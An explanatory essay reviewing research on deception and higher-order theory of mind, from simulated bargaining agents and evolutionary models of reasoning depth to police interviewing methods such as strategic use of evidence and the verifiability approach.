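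Once a type has failed, she never considers it again. She plays as usual as long as at least one type remains. When none is left, she concludes that she is facing someone outside her model of the world. Her beliefs about him are then useless, so she switches to a fixed policy that doesn't depend on them. In the ultimatum game, she refuses every remaining offer, a policy game theorists call a grim trigger.

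People sometimes respond like this too. Hula, Vilares and colleagues modelled irritation in a repeated trust game in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (2018), and Alon and colleagues took the idea of a complete refusal to cooperate partly from that work.

### How the threat changes the offers

A receiver who detects the deception and punishes it by refusing every offer earns nothing, so she ends up poorer than one who never notices and accepts offers as low as 0.1. Punishment benefits her only if the sender anticipates it and makes better offers to avoid it.

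The deeper sender anticipates her detector, because he can simulate it along with the rest of her reasoning. He still pretends to be random, but now he has to vary his offers so that they don't compress too well, and add enough generous ones to keep her earnings within the range she expects. In one setting, this cut the ratio of his earnings to hers by more than 40%.

The deceiver with the lower threshold kept up the pretence until the tests would have forced him to make offers that didn't benefit him, then let the alarm go off, which ended the bargaining. The deceiver who wanted to keep half often wouldn't play, because imitating a random sender convincingly meant giving away half on average, which left him no better off than his minimum. He took part only when the tests were lenient.

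The defence doesn't make either sender honest. Alon and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The receiver checks how random the offers look, so the sender learns to make them look more random. He still lies about what kind of sender he is, but he gains less from the lie.

### A defence without a running score

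The receiver can compare her earnings with her expectations only if she knows her earnings. In another game from the same paper, she can't make this comparison during play because the players learn their scores only at the end.

In each of 12 rounds, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column. One of two payoff tables is picked at random at the start, and only the row player knows which. Each number in the tables is the amount the row player wins from the column player.

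| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game A, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game B, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game B, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the real game is A. A row player at depth −1 assumes that the column player picks at random, so he plays the top row, which averages 2, compared with 0.67 for the bottom row. A column player at depth 0 works out from this that the game is A and plays middle, where she loses nothing.

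A row player at depth 1 starts with the bottom row instead. A column player who falls for this trick concludes that it is game B and plays left, so she loses 4 each time. But a column player at depth 2 recognises the trick. She plays right and wins 2 from him for as long as he keeps playing the bottom row. In his model she should have been fooled, so he can't explain her moves and attributes them to random mistakes.

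Now it is the deceiver who needs protection from someone who reasons more deeply. He doesn't know his score, so he can only test whether her moves are typical. For this game the researchers used a simpler test than compression, which compares how often she makes each move with how often his model says she should:

|observed share − expected share| ≤ δ × expected share

Here δ sets how much deviation he tolerates. He expects her to play left almost every time, so if she plays right even a few times, the alarm goes off. He then plays the row whose worst outcome is least bad, a policy called minimax. In game A that is the top row, where his worst outcome is zero. She responds by playing middle, and both get zero.

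So he ends up choosing the same row as a player who had never thought of deceiving her. The defence works here even though he can't see his score, but it depends on the expected behaviour being very regular. The same frequency test would never identify a random sender in the ultimatum game. With δ at 0.3, each of the 11 possible offers would have to appear exactly once in 12 rounds, which is impossible because that fills only 11 of them.

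### False alarms

The defence also has drawbacks in the ultimatum game. Alon and colleagues tried five settings for the strictness of the compression test and five for the earnings test, and ran the game 50 times with each of the 25 combinations (the caption to their results gives 20). The receiver played against either a deceiver or a sender who really was random.

With strict settings, the receiver often flagged the innocent random sender, refused to deal with him, and earned almost nothing. He couldn't win her back because he didn't react to her refusals. Against deceivers, her average earnings ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 a round, depending on the settings and the deceiver's threshold. Some combinations of settings more than halved what she earned from the low-threshold deceiver. No setting was best against all three senders.

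The earnings test's design helps explain the false alarms. At 0.3, one of the settings the researchers illustrate, the algorithm as written requires her total to fall between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated games. A truly random sender will miss that range more than half the time in any one round, and a single miss rules him out for good. A deceiver can calculate the range and choose his next offer to stay inside it. A strict test may therefore be easier for a liar to pass than for an innocent partner, who isn't trying to pass it.

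The fairer outcomes also call for caution. A smaller gap between the players' payoffs can mean that the receiver got more, or that the bargaining broke down early and both got less. How strict the receiver should be depends on how many of her partners are deceivers, which the simulations don't establish.

### Too much suspicion

People might also have false alarms of this kind. Someone with an over-sensitive detector would keep suspecting others without being able to say of what. Alon and colleagues point out that this would resemble paranoia even in a person who doesn't reason unusually deeply. In the basic version of the earnings test, the alarm also goes off when the receiver earns more than she expected, so such a person would be suspicious of unexpected kindness too.

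In earlier work, Alon and colleagues proposed a different cause, which is that people attribute too much thought to others. In their example, a man waves to a friend in the street and she doesn't wave back. She may not have seen him. A more elaborate explanation is that she saw him and ignored him, and a still more elaborate one is that she followed him there to upset him by not waving.

In one study, a receiver at depth 2 faced partners much simpler than she expected. Because she knew that a deceiver might pretend to be random, she took five rounds on average to recognise a sender who really was random, compared with two for a receiver at depth 0.

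The receiver did worse with an ordinary depth −1 threshold sender. She expected a deceiver to open more generously than he did, so she concluded he was random. Since refusing a random sender is pointless, she accepted most of what he offered. But he raises his offers only after a refusal, so he kept offering very little. A few refusals would have shown her that she was wrong, but she saw no reason to refuse. A receiver at depth 0 would have got him to raise his offers within a few rounds.

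This trap is a plausible account of how a false belief about someone can make itself resistant to evidence, but it fits paranoia less well. The receiver mistakenly thinks that her partner can't be influenced, not that he wants to harm her, and this makes her passive rather than hostile. The suspicion of malice shows up mainly in the extra rounds she needs to recognise a random sender.

The researchers also made all the non-random players' choices much noisier. The depth-2 receiver then mistook random offers for the clumsy play of a well-meaning sender. Unpredictable behaviour therefore made her suspicious only if she assumed that her partner intended it.

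Evidence from people so far addresses this question only indirectly. *Schizophrenia and Increased Distrust-Based Competitiveness in Interpersonal Interactions* defines persecutory delusions as beliefs that others are intentionally trying to cause one harm. These delusions are a symptom of schizophrenia, but milder forms are common in the general population. *Paranoia and conspiracy* reports that people in a trust game attributed more harmful intent to a pair of players who formed a cohesive group. It also describes earlier games in which people, however paranoid, thought that unfair players intended more harm than fair ones. These results suggest that people infer bad intentions from poor treatment and from signs that others are acting together, but they don't show how deeply anyone was reasoning.

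Alon and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which people would play the ultimatum game against computers that reason at different depths. If reasoning too deeply causes paranoia, paranoid people should do worse than others against simple partners but just as well against deceptive ones. If an over-sensitive alarm is the cause, we might expect them to break off with any partner that behaves oddly, whether or not it is deceiving them.

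The trap also depends on the receiver assuming that every non-random sender has a depth of exactly 1. In a cognitive hierarchy, she would allow for opponents at several depths and could recognise the simple threshold sender. The researchers suggest this as a remedy, though it requires more computation. People might also start out wary and reason less deeply once a partner has proved harmless. If so, paranoia could mean being slow to drop that initial wariness.

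### How much depends on the assumptions?

The deceiver in the ultimatum game can pass for a random sender only because the receiver thinks that such senders exist and that bargaining with them is pointless. Few people bargain at random in real life, but many claim that they can't change their offer. A shop assistant who says that head office sets the prices likewise gives the customer a reason to stop haggling, and may be lying.

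The receiver also assumes that her partner's type never changes, so once a type has failed a test, she never reconsiders it. Real people change their minds, get tired or run short of money. If a fair partner has one bad month, she will treat him as an unknown schemer from then on. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, so that she could respond mildly to weak evidence.

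An alarm shows her only that her model is wrong. The researchers assume the cause is a partner who reasons more deeply, but he could instead have tastes she hadn't thought of, or she could have misjudged how often people make mistakes. A partner who does reason more deeply might even be giving her more than she expected because he is kind. She can't safely assume this, though, because generosity can also be part of a trap, as when the witch in *Hansel and Gretel* gives the children a good meal and a bed for the night before locking Hansel up.

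Knowing the payoffs also matters, because a receiver in the ultimatum game learns what she has earned after every round and can compare it with what each type would have given her. Many victims of deception can't do this. An investor in a fraudulent fund may see excellent returns on paper for years, so comparing them with her expectations would reassure her until the money disappeared. To detect the fraud sooner, she would have to notice that the returns were strangely regular.

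Finally, the deceiver knows exactly how the detector works. This lets him calculate how far he can go without setting it off, but the deterrence also depends on it. A deceiver who didn't know about the detector would make the same low offers as before and set it off, and both players would get nothing for the rest of the game. The receiver would do best if the deceiver knew that she would punish him but not exactly when, because he would then have to leave a margin for error. The simulations don't include a deceiver with this uncertainty.

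## Does deception drive ever deeper reasoning about minds?

In the simulations of bargaining players, the researchers fixed how deeply each player reasoned. Depth could change over many generations, or among people who copy whatever works. According to the arms-race argument, it should keep rising, because successful lies give an advantage to listeners who see through them, and suspicious listeners give an advantage to liars who anticipate the suspicion.

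Suppose many Anns play the coin game against many Bens, and players who win more coins have more imitators. At first every Ann is honest and every Ben trusts her, so Ben always gets the coin. An Ann who lies wins every round, so lying spreads. Once more than half of the Anns are lying, a Ben who opens the other box wins more often than a trusting one, so suspicion spreads. Once more than half of the Bens are suspicious, a double bluff works better than a lie.

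The double bluffer reasons at order three but says "left", exactly as the honest Ann did at order zero. Against suspicious Bens, she does no better than someone who has never thought of lying. If deep reasoning takes any extra time or energy, honest Anns will replace her. A Ben at order four, who expects the double bluff, opens the box Ann names, as he would have done at order zero. So the players' behaviour can cycle without anybody's reasoning getting deeper.

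Deeper reasoning is useful in this game only if it helps a player tell opponents apart. If Ann can work out which opponents are suspicious, she will do better than a player who habitually lies or one who habitually tells the truth.

### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

The arms-race argument draws heavily on *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a 1988 book edited by the primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten. According to the hypothesis named after the book, animals evolved intelligence about other individuals because it let them deceive and manipulate their rivals. Finding fruit also takes intelligence, but only rivals can evolve greater intelligence in response.

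Manipulation does not require reasoning about minds. Nautilus' *The Dark Side of Smart* gives the example of male mice, whose scent can alter the timing of a female's reproduction. The hypothesis concerns animals that have to influence one another through what the other animal sees, expects or believes.

Whiten and Byrne collected primatologists' observations of what they called tactical deception, in which an animal gains by using ordinary behaviour in a way that another animal is likely to misread. In a well-known case, a young baboon watched an adult female dig up food, looked around and screamed. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the food.

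He may have wanted his mother to believe that the female had attacked him, or he may have screamed in real fear on an earlier occasion, got food when his mother came running, and learned to repeat it. De Weerd and colleagues note that critics of animal theory of mind often propose explanations like the second, which combine past experience with simple mechanisms such as stress. Whiten and Byrne's definition covers both possibilities, so an act can be tactical deception without being intended to cause a false belief.

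A single observation can't settle the question, because nobody knows what the animal had already learned. Experiments give researchers more control. Brian Hare and colleagues found in 2000 that low-ranking chimpanzees use what a dominant rival can see to decide which food to go for. Rhesus macaques prefer to steal a grape from a person who can't see it. In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported that only scrub jays that had stolen food themselves hid their food again after another bird had watched them hide it. Some researchers think these jays were attributing their own thieving intentions to the onlooker.

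These results are harder to explain as one learned trick, but the animals might still be following rules about where others are looking. Cecilia Heyes wrote in 2015 that some 35 years of research had produced no consensus on whether any animal attributes any mental state. A year later, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues found that apes looked towards the place where a person falsely believed an object to be. At most, this is a first-order attribution, and none of these experiments tests for beliefs about beliefs.

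A difficulty for the arms-race argument is that only humans clearly use higher-order theory of mind, although many animals live in groups, compete and conceal things from one another. If deception were enough to drive ever deeper reasoning about minds, we might expect to find such reasoning in more species.

### Sarkadi's simulated society

Sarkadi (2023), in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, tested the argument with a simulation called the Evolutionary Deception Game. Some agents in a society deceived others, some investigated deception, and both kinds varied in their level of theory of mind. He put their strategies under evolutionary pressure to see which became dominant.

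Higher levels of theory of mind emerged, but they affected deceivers and investigators differently. Investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them, which produced a cycle of dominance that Sarkadi describes as an arms race. The coin game has a similar asymmetry. Ben needs order two to see through Ann's order-one lie, and order four to see through her order-three bluff by reasoning about her.

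The outcome also depended on population size and on social learning, in which agents pick up strategies from each other. This suggests that deception leads to an arms race only under certain conditions. Sarkadi's agents also lived in a society built around deceiving and investigating, whereas most people spend much of their time dealing with others who are telling the truth. A suspicious investigator may do badly among truthful people.

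Alon, in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, contrasts Sarkadi's results with his own, in which deep reasoners sometimes harmed themselves by being too suspicious. I don't think the results conflict, because Alon gave his players fixed depths of reasoning and matched them with particular partners, whereas Sarkadi let strategies compete. Together, the results suggest that the value of deeper reasoning depends on how many deceivers there are.

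### Why does third-order reasoning add so little?

De Weerd and colleagues set out to test the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis by having simulated agents play competitive games. They wanted to see whether higher orders of theory of mind would give an agent an advantage, but their agents gained little from a third order.

One of their games was rock-paper-scissors. If Ann usually plays rock, Ben should play paper. If Ann expects paper, she should play scissors, and if Ben expects scissors, he should play rock. The best reply to rock is paper again, so the reasoning repeats every three steps. With so few actions, a player who reasons many steps ahead soon ends up making the same moves as one who reasons only a few.

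To test whether this was limiting their agents, the researchers added a version with five actions, each of which beats exactly one other, so it takes five steps to return to the start. They also tried rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, in which every action loses to two others. This makes opponents harder to model, because an agent that predicts Ann will expect paper still can't tell whether she will answer with scissors or lizard.

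The fourth game, Limited Bidding, requires planning. Each player has five tokens worth 1 to 5 and bids one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round. Playing the 5 early secures a round but leaves only lower tokens for later rounds.

Third-order reasoning added little in any of the four games, so the short loop in rock-paper-scissors can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that few opponents reason deeply enough to make it useful. An agent with third-order theory of mind gains from the extra layer only when its opponent is using second-order reasoning. Against an opponent that reasons less deeply, it uses the same models that a second-order agent already has.

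An opponent can also make deeper reasoning useless by choosing at random. In all four games, a player who does this scores zero on average however deeply the other player reasons, because there is no pattern to exploit. In the coin game, Ann could toss another coin to decide which box to name, and Ben would then learn nothing from her. People are poor at behaving randomly, though, which leaves patterns for a good mind-reader to find.

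Deception may not be the main reason higher-order reasoning is useful. In a later paper, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) concluded that higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations. Negotiators compete over how to divide the gains, but they both want a deal, so each benefits from understanding what the other is trying to communicate. If such situations favoured higher-order reasoning in our ancestors, the ability to tell complicated lies may have been a side effect.

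### Can evolution favour shallow reasoning?

The obvious explanation for why people reason about minds only to a limited depth is that deeper reasoning is more demanding. In 2014, Marie Devaine, Guillaume Hollard and Jean Daunizeau built an evolutionary model to see whether limits could arise even if deeper reasoning made no extra biological demands. They simulated agents with different levels of theory of mind, measured how well each did against the others, and calculated which levels natural selection would favour.

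They found two reasons why the depth of reasoning could be limited. In competition, highly sophisticated agents couldn't fully exploit simpler ones, because an agent that considers many kinds of opponent has to learn from a limited number of moves which kind it is facing. Meanwhile, a simpler agent with fewer possibilities to consider may already be responding well. To the researchers' surprise, cooperation also favoured lower levels. A partner who says what she means is easiest to work with if one takes her at her word. Ben at order two doesn't do this, so he loses the coin to an honest Ann.

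*Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (Lenaerts et al., 2024) reached a related conclusion with the centipede game. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player can either end the game and take the larger share of a pot, or pass and let the pot grow. A player who reasons through to the end sees that the last person to move should take the larger share, so the person before should take it first, and so on back to the opening move. If both players reason this way, the game ends immediately and they get very little. In the simulations, limited reasoning evolved and flourished as long as agents sometimes made mistakes and could hope for larger gains later. An optimistic bias evolved with it, and the resulting behaviour was close to people's average behaviour in experiments.

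The centipede game doesn't involve lying, so results from it concern depth of reasoning in general. Heller and Mohlin (2020) modelled deception directly in *Coevolution of deception and preferences*. In their model, an agent with a higher cognitive level, which takes more resources to maintain, can completely deceive anyone at a lower level about its wants and intentions. Even so, a population can be stable only if it is efficient, which roughly means that its members are not all stuck with a worse outcome than they could achieve together. Heller and Mohlin expect higher levels to have a smaller advantage when successful deception is less powerful. Deception is usually less powerful than in their model, since even a good liar rarely controls everything the victim believes about him.

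### How deeply do people actually reason?

Most adults don't seem to reason very deeply in games. In Aces and Eights, three players each get two cards from a set of four aces and four eights. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and they take turns saying whether they know what they hold. If Ben says he doesn't know, Ann can conclude that he doesn't see four aces. If she can see that the third player has two aces, she knows that she doesn't have two aces herself. This takes first-order reasoning about Ben, and later turns can require deeper reasoning. Top and colleagues report that researchers who fitted logical models to people's answers estimated that most players used first-order theory of mind.

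The Mod game gives players more reason to think ahead. The possible actions form a circle, and a player scores a point for every other player whose choice is one step behind hers. In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, Top, de Weerd and colleagues (2025) also let players send each other signals. The players mostly lied and competed, even though cooperating was faster and earned more points. They usually reasoned no further than second order. Frequent deception alongside such shallow reasoning fits poorly with a simple version of the arms-race argument, though a short experiment can't show what would evolve over generations.

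Studies that use stories give higher estimates. In 1998, Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall asked people what the characters in a story thought about each other's thoughts. People answered reasonably well up to about the fourth order, as in "Ann thinks that Ben believes that Carla hopes that Dan knows", but made far more mistakes at the fifth.

One reason for the disagreement is that a story gives readers the nested beliefs, while a player has to work out which ones matter and turn them into a move, often while remembering earlier rounds. Games between two people also keep returning to the same two minds, as in "Ann thinks that Ben thinks that Ann thinks". Stories often have several characters, and Top and colleagues cite evidence that a chain in which each person is different may be easier to follow.

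A player's moves also depend on how deeply she expects her opponent to reason. Someone capable of fourth-order reasoning should still play at order one if she expects opponents at order zero. Game results therefore show the depth of reasoning people use, which may be less than the depth they are capable of. Training, prompts and feedback can increase people's use of theory of mind, which supports this interpretation. But games can also make people seem to reason more deeply than they do, since a player can learn to avoid the obvious choice without thinking about why.

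The evidence here gives little reason to expect deception to deepen reasoning about minds without limit. Working memory and processing speed both correlate with mentalising, and people are slower and less accurate when they reason about another person's mind than about a mechanical balance scale. If each layer of reasoning adds to the mental effort, deeper reasoning may become harder just as it becomes less useful.

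### Lies that go over the listener's head

A deep lie can also fail because the listener is too shallow to understand it. Top and colleagues developed a formal logic that shows how this could happen. It gives each agent beliefs at particular orders of theory of mind and includes this rule for two different agents *i* and *j*:

Bᵢᵐ Bⱼˡ ⊥, whenever *l* ≥ *m*

B means "believes" and ⊥ is a contradiction. Taken literally, the rule means that an agent at order *m* believes that any other mind of the same or a higher order believes contradictions. The researchers interpret this as the agent being confused, because such minds don't exist from its point of view. For an agent at order zero, no other minds exist.

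In their example, adapted to the coin game, Ann reasons at order one and knows the coin is in the left box. Ben reasons at order zero and has no idea where it is. Ann lies, "I don't believe it's in the left box."

When someone makes a statement in this logic, each listener rules out the possibilities that don't fit the statement as he understands it. Ann's sentence is about her belief, so Ben would have to take her perspective to understand it. He can't, and the logic lets him treat the sentence as if it had no content. He rules nothing out and still thinks the coin could be in either box. The result is the same if Ann says, "I believe it isn't in the left box."

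Ben escapes this lie only because it is about Ann's mind. If she had said "it's in the right box", he could have understood and believed her. The crime boss with the suspected informant faces the same problem, because his trick works only if the henchman thinks about what the boss believes.

However, Ben may simplify what he fails to understand instead of ignoring it. The researchers also describe a listener who removes layers of belief from the start of a sentence until he can follow the rest. He would turn "I believe it isn't in the left box" into "it isn't in the left box" and then open the wrong box. So a shallow listener could be immune to a lie about someone's beliefs or fall for a simpler version of it.

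Evidence from children gives some support to cutting. Five-year-olds who fail second-order false-belief questions tend to give the answer first-order reasoning would produce, rather than guessing. Other experiments suggest that children who can't represent someone else's belief answer from their own point of view. The researchers recommend testing how adults deal with statements beyond their depth, because the logic alone doesn't determine which approach people take.

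People's statements can also reveal how deeply they reason. In another of the paper's examples, Ann reasons at order two and doesn't know whether Ben reasons at order zero or order one. When he truthfully says something about what she considers possible, she learns that he reasons at least at order one. A liar who talks about other people's beliefs may likewise give a perceptive listener reason to be wary of her.

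If listeners who reason shallowly ignore deeply nested lies, a liar gains nothing by reasoning several steps ahead of everyone else. Reasoning would have to deepen gradually, because each new level would become useful only once enough opponents had reached the level below.

### When should escalation continue?

The share of opponents needed to make deeper reasoning worthwhile depends on the stakes. If an extra layer of reasoning gains *g* against the opponents it works on, has no effect on the rest and uses up *c* every time, it is worthwhile only when the share of such opponents is greater than *c/g*. The share must be higher if the extra layer leads to mistakes with everybody else, as suspicion does when it makes Ben distrust an honest Ann. In the coin game, suspecting every statement is worthwhile only when more than half are lies. In the marble game, the threshold is 26%, because believing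 a false report of seven loses a player much more than wrongly challenging a true one.

We should therefore expect reasoning to deepen where lies are common and harmful, opponents meet often enough to learn each other's habits, and neither side can easily check the facts. Spies and professional poker players may meet these conditions. Even they have reason to stop when an opponent becomes unpredictable, or when another layer of reasoning leads back to a move they would have made with fewer layers.

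Most everyday conversation doesn't call for ever deeper reasoning about minds. People usually tell the truth, so a listener who always looks for a third-order trick will mostly suspect tricks that aren't there. Listeners can also avoid such reasoning by checking what they are told. If Ben may look in both boxes, he can see what is in them whether Ann is lying or double bluffing, so he gains nothing by reasoning more deeply than she does.

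## How do investigators use what a suspect believes they know?

If Ben had looked in one of the boxes before asking Ann about the coin, he could catch her in a lie without guessing how deeply she reasons, as long as he didn't reveal that he had looked. Police investigators are often in this position. They usually have some evidence when they interview a suspect, and the suspect doesn't know how much.

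Experience in asking questions doesn't seem to be enough to detect lies. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, Hartwig (2005) had 30 police officers, who averaged almost 22 years' service, question students who might have taken part in a staged drug deal. The officers could ask whatever they liked but judged only 56.7% of the students correctly, not significantly better than guessing. They were exactly as accurate when they watched a colleague's interview on video.

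### Predicting what a suspect will do

In 2008, Pär Anders Granhag and Hartwig argued that investigators could do better with "instrumental mindreading", which aims to predict how a suspect will behave. The interviewer doesn't have to work out what the suspect is thinking or feeling at a given moment, the skill that most tests of mindreading measure.

The predictions depend on a difference in how guilty and innocent suspects plan. A guilty suspect wants to keep information from the interviewer. If she admits being at the scene, she may tell him something he didn't know, but if she denies it and he has a witness, he will know she is lying. She therefore has to plan around what she thinks he knows. An innocent suspect often sees no need to plan, because she expects the truth to clear her.

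Hartwig and colleagues asked 82 students how they had approached a police interview about a staged theft. About 60% of the guilty students had prepared a strategy, compared with 38% of the innocent ones. The guilty students' strategies varied widely, from giving plenty of detail to avoiding outright lies, while the innocent students mostly said they had told it as it happened. Of the innocent students, 83% expected the interviewer to believe them, compared with 51% of the guilty ones. Many of the innocent students thought that their innocence showed.

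### One case, step by step

Suppose somebody stole a cash box from a tennis club's office on Saturday afternoon. A neighbour saw Ann's car outside at three o'clock, and Ann's fingerprints are on the drawer that held the box. She may be the thief, or she may have stopped by to look for a key. Ben interviews her using a technique that Granhag, Hartwig and colleagues call the strategic use of evidence.

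Before the interview, Ben considers innocent explanations for each piece of evidence. Somebody else might have driven the car, or the fingerprints might be a week old. He plans questions that would bring out these explanations without revealing why he is asking.

He starts by asking Ann to describe her Saturday in her own words. She will probably mention the club if she is innocent and leave it out if she is guilty.

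He then asks more specific questions. Does she own a car, and what does it look like? Did she or anyone else drive it on Saturday, and where? When was she last in the club office, and what did she touch? An innocent Ann who forgot to mention the visit may remember it now, and if her brother borrowed the car, she can say so. A guilty Ann must either admit she was there or deny it. If she denies it and says nobody else used the car, she can't plausibly blame her brother later.

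Only after this does Ben reveal the evidence, compare it with her statement and ask her to explain any differences.

| Evidence | What Ann might have said if innocent | What Ann might have said if guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Her car was outside the club at three | "I stopped there to look for a key." | "I drove to the supermarket and straight home." |
| Her fingerprints are on the drawer | "I looked in the desk." | "I haven't been in the office for months." |

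If Ben had opened with the evidence, a guilty Ann could have said she was looking for a key. Her statement would then match what an innocent Ann would say, and Ben would have to judge her by her manner.

Ben relies on a second-order thought, "Ann believes that I don't know about her car". Unlike in the coin game, he has some control over whether this thought is true. His silence may deceive her even though he tells no lies.

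### What three hours of training achieved

In an experiment published in 2006, Hartwig and colleagues tested the technique on 82 police trainees. Each trainee read a short case file and interviewed one student. The guilty students had committed a staged theft. The researchers modelled the experiment on an earlier one, in which the thieves took money from a briefcase in a shop and the innocent students ran an errand there that required them to touch the briefcase. The witness reports and fingerprints were therefore genuine for both groups.

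Half the trainees first had about three hours of training. They learned to identify the incriminating facts in a case file, plan questions about them and hold the evidence back until the end of the interview. They also practised on each other. The training didn't cover behavioural signs of lying. The other trainees interviewed in whatever way they chose.

| | Trained interviewers | Untrained interviewers |
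|---|---|---|
| Liars they judged to be lying | 86% | 55% |
| Truth tellers they judged to be truthful | 85% | 57% |
| All correct judgements | 85.4% | 56.1% |

Liars contradicted the evidence more often when the interviewer was trained, whereas truth tellers were equally consistent with trained and untrained interviewers. The more a suspect contradicted the evidence, the more likely trained interviewers were to judge that she was lying. Untrained interviewers showed no significant tendency of this kind. About 42% of the liars who faced a trained interviewer thought he had believed them, but the trained interviewers had believed only 14%.

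The improvement is impressive, but each group had only 41 interviewers, so the true accuracy of trained interviewers could plausibly be from about 72% to 93%. The researchers also didn't test whether the training's effect lasted.

The experiment can't separate the effect of withholding evidence from the effect of better questions or of knowing what to look for. In the earlier experiment, Hartwig and colleagues varied only when the interviewer revealed the evidence. Students who watched videos of the interviews were right 61.7% of the time when he revealed it at the end, and 42.9% when he revealed it at the start. Late disclosure helped them more with liars than with truth tellers, only about half of whom they recognised. Hartwig suggests that they treated contradictions with the evidence as a sign of lying but didn't treat agreement with it as a sign of honesty.

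An interviewer, unlike someone judging a video, can use reasoning about a suspect's beliefs to choose what to ask and what to conceal. The trainees didn't need to be especially good at this reasoning. The researchers had already worked out what guilty and innocent suspects were likely to believe, so a trainee could follow the steps without thinking much about the suspect's mind.

Such training takes a lot of time and preparation, so *Strategic Use of Evidence Training* tested practice interviews with suspects simulated by a language model. Some of what the interviewers learned carried over to interviews with human mock suspects, but the advantage over instruction alone was not very robust.

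### When should the interviewer reveal the evidence?

*A meta‐analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz, 2021) compared disclosing evidence early with disclosing it all at the end, and with disclosing it gradually, where the interviewer questions the suspect about each piece before showing it. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more with late or gradual disclosure than with early disclosure. But smaller experiments tended to find larger effects, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, so the true benefit may be smaller than it looks.

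A later set of meta-analyses, *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, pooled 52 studies with about 4,370 participants and compared four kinds of consistency. The table gives the difference between liars and truth tellers in standard deviations. The last column shows how often a judge could be right from that difference alone, assuming that half the suspects are lying, both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the judge uses the best cut-off.

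| What the interviewer compares | How much less consistent liars were | Best accuracy from this cue |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of one statement | 0.22 | 54% |
| One person's statements at different times | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 (not significant) | 58% |
| The statement and the evidence | 1.38 | 75% |

Liars were about as consistent from one telling to the next as truth tellers, although people often take it as a bad sign when a story changes. This consistency makes sense, since a liar can remember her own story, but she can't make it fit evidence she hasn't heard about. The gap between liars and truth tellers in how well their stories fit the evidence was largest when interviewers revealed the evidence late or gradually.

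The 75% average is lower than the 85% that the trained interviewers achieved, which suggests that most interviewers should expect to do a little worse than they did. But the average includes interviews with early disclosure, which probably lowered it.

Police have often revealed their evidence at the start instead. Richard Leo, who observed American interrogations in the 1990s, found that many began this way, and some interrogation manuals recommended it. Officers may have become more careful since then. In *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions*, 69 officers planned an interview for a fictitious murder case, and more often intended to get the suspect's account before revealing their evidence. However, they gave these plans on a questionnaire and might act differently in a real interview.

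### Making suspects think the interviewer knows more

Ben can also benefit if Ann overestimates what he knows. According to *Making Perpetrators Disclose More Information*, a suspect's view of the evidence against her affects how she tries to convince the interviewer. The more evidence she thinks he has, the riskier it looks to withhold information.

Suppose Ben has evidence about where Ann was before and after the theft, but none about where she was at three o'clock, when it happened. He asks about the morning, hears her account and shows her a receipt that contradicts it. He does the same for the evening. When he then asks about three o'clock, she may assume he has evidence about that too and admit to being at the club.

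*Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions from guilty suspects* (2015) tested a tactic of this kind. Ninety people carried out several mock criminal tasks, and interviewers then either confronted them with contradictions, disclosed the evidence early, or disclosed none. As the researchers had predicted, the confrontational interview produced more contradictions between the suspects' statements and the evidence. In this tactic, unlike the basic technique, Ben wants Ann to change her story and tell him something new, so he has to let her see that her lies have failed.

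An interviewer can also reveal what he knows by accident. In their 1996 interpersonal deception theory, David Buller and Judee Burgoon describe deception as an exchange in which both people keep adjusting to each other. The liar manages her words, behaviour and image, but may also show signs of nerves that she can't control. The listener shows his suspicion in what he says and does, and the liar notices and adapts.

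If Ben raises his eyebrows when Ann says she drove straight home, he partly discloses his evidence. She may then claim to remember that she stopped at the club. Ben has to hide his suspicion as well as the case file to keep her from finding out what he knows.

The theory describes these exchanges better than it predicts them. According to the theory, suspicion makes people both more controlled and more likely to show uncontrolled signs of stress, so it can seem to be confirmed whether a liar grows calmer or more agitated. In 1996, Bella DePaulo and colleagues objected that it lacked a central mechanism to explain people's behaviour. Taking part in a conversation also doesn't necessarily make someone better at detecting lies. Hartwig reviews experiments in which people who only watched an interview detected lies at least as well as the interviewers, though the interviewers had to follow a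 script.

### Details that an investigator could check

Interviewers need evidence to use the strategic use of evidence technique. Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher developed the verifiability approach, which interviewers can use without any. Liars want to give plenty of detail because detailed stories sound honest, but they also worry that investigators will check what they say. They can address both concerns by giving details that nobody can check.

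For example, if Ann says she spent the afternoon in the park watching a man play with his dog, Ben cannot easily check this. If she says she paid for a coffee by card and talked to her neighbour in the queue, he can look for the payment and ask the neighbour. He counts the details he could check, and may also work out what share of the total they make up.

*The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso and colleagues, pooled results from 1,532 people and found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.42 standard deviations. By the same calculation as in the table above, a judge who used only this difference would be right at most 58% of the time, a modest gain over guessing. But Ben can also check the details.

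Telling suspects about this lie-detection method can make it work better, even though disclosing a method usually gives liars a chance to defeat it. *Applying the Verifiability Approach After a Delay* reports that when interviewers announced that they would look for checkable details, truth tellers provided more of them and liars did not. If Ann is innocent, she may not think to mention how she paid for her coffee until she learns that it could help her, but if she was never in the café, she would have to risk inventing a payment that interviewers could check.

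A better-prepared liar could have bought the coffee before going to the club. According to a guide to the approach from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, a checkable detail doesn't necessarily prove that an account is true. If Ann names a friend who was with her, for instance, Ben has to find out whether the friend was there, because confirming that the friend exists tells him little. In one meta-analysis, the difference between liars and truth tellers was also smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible, as real suspects nearly always do.

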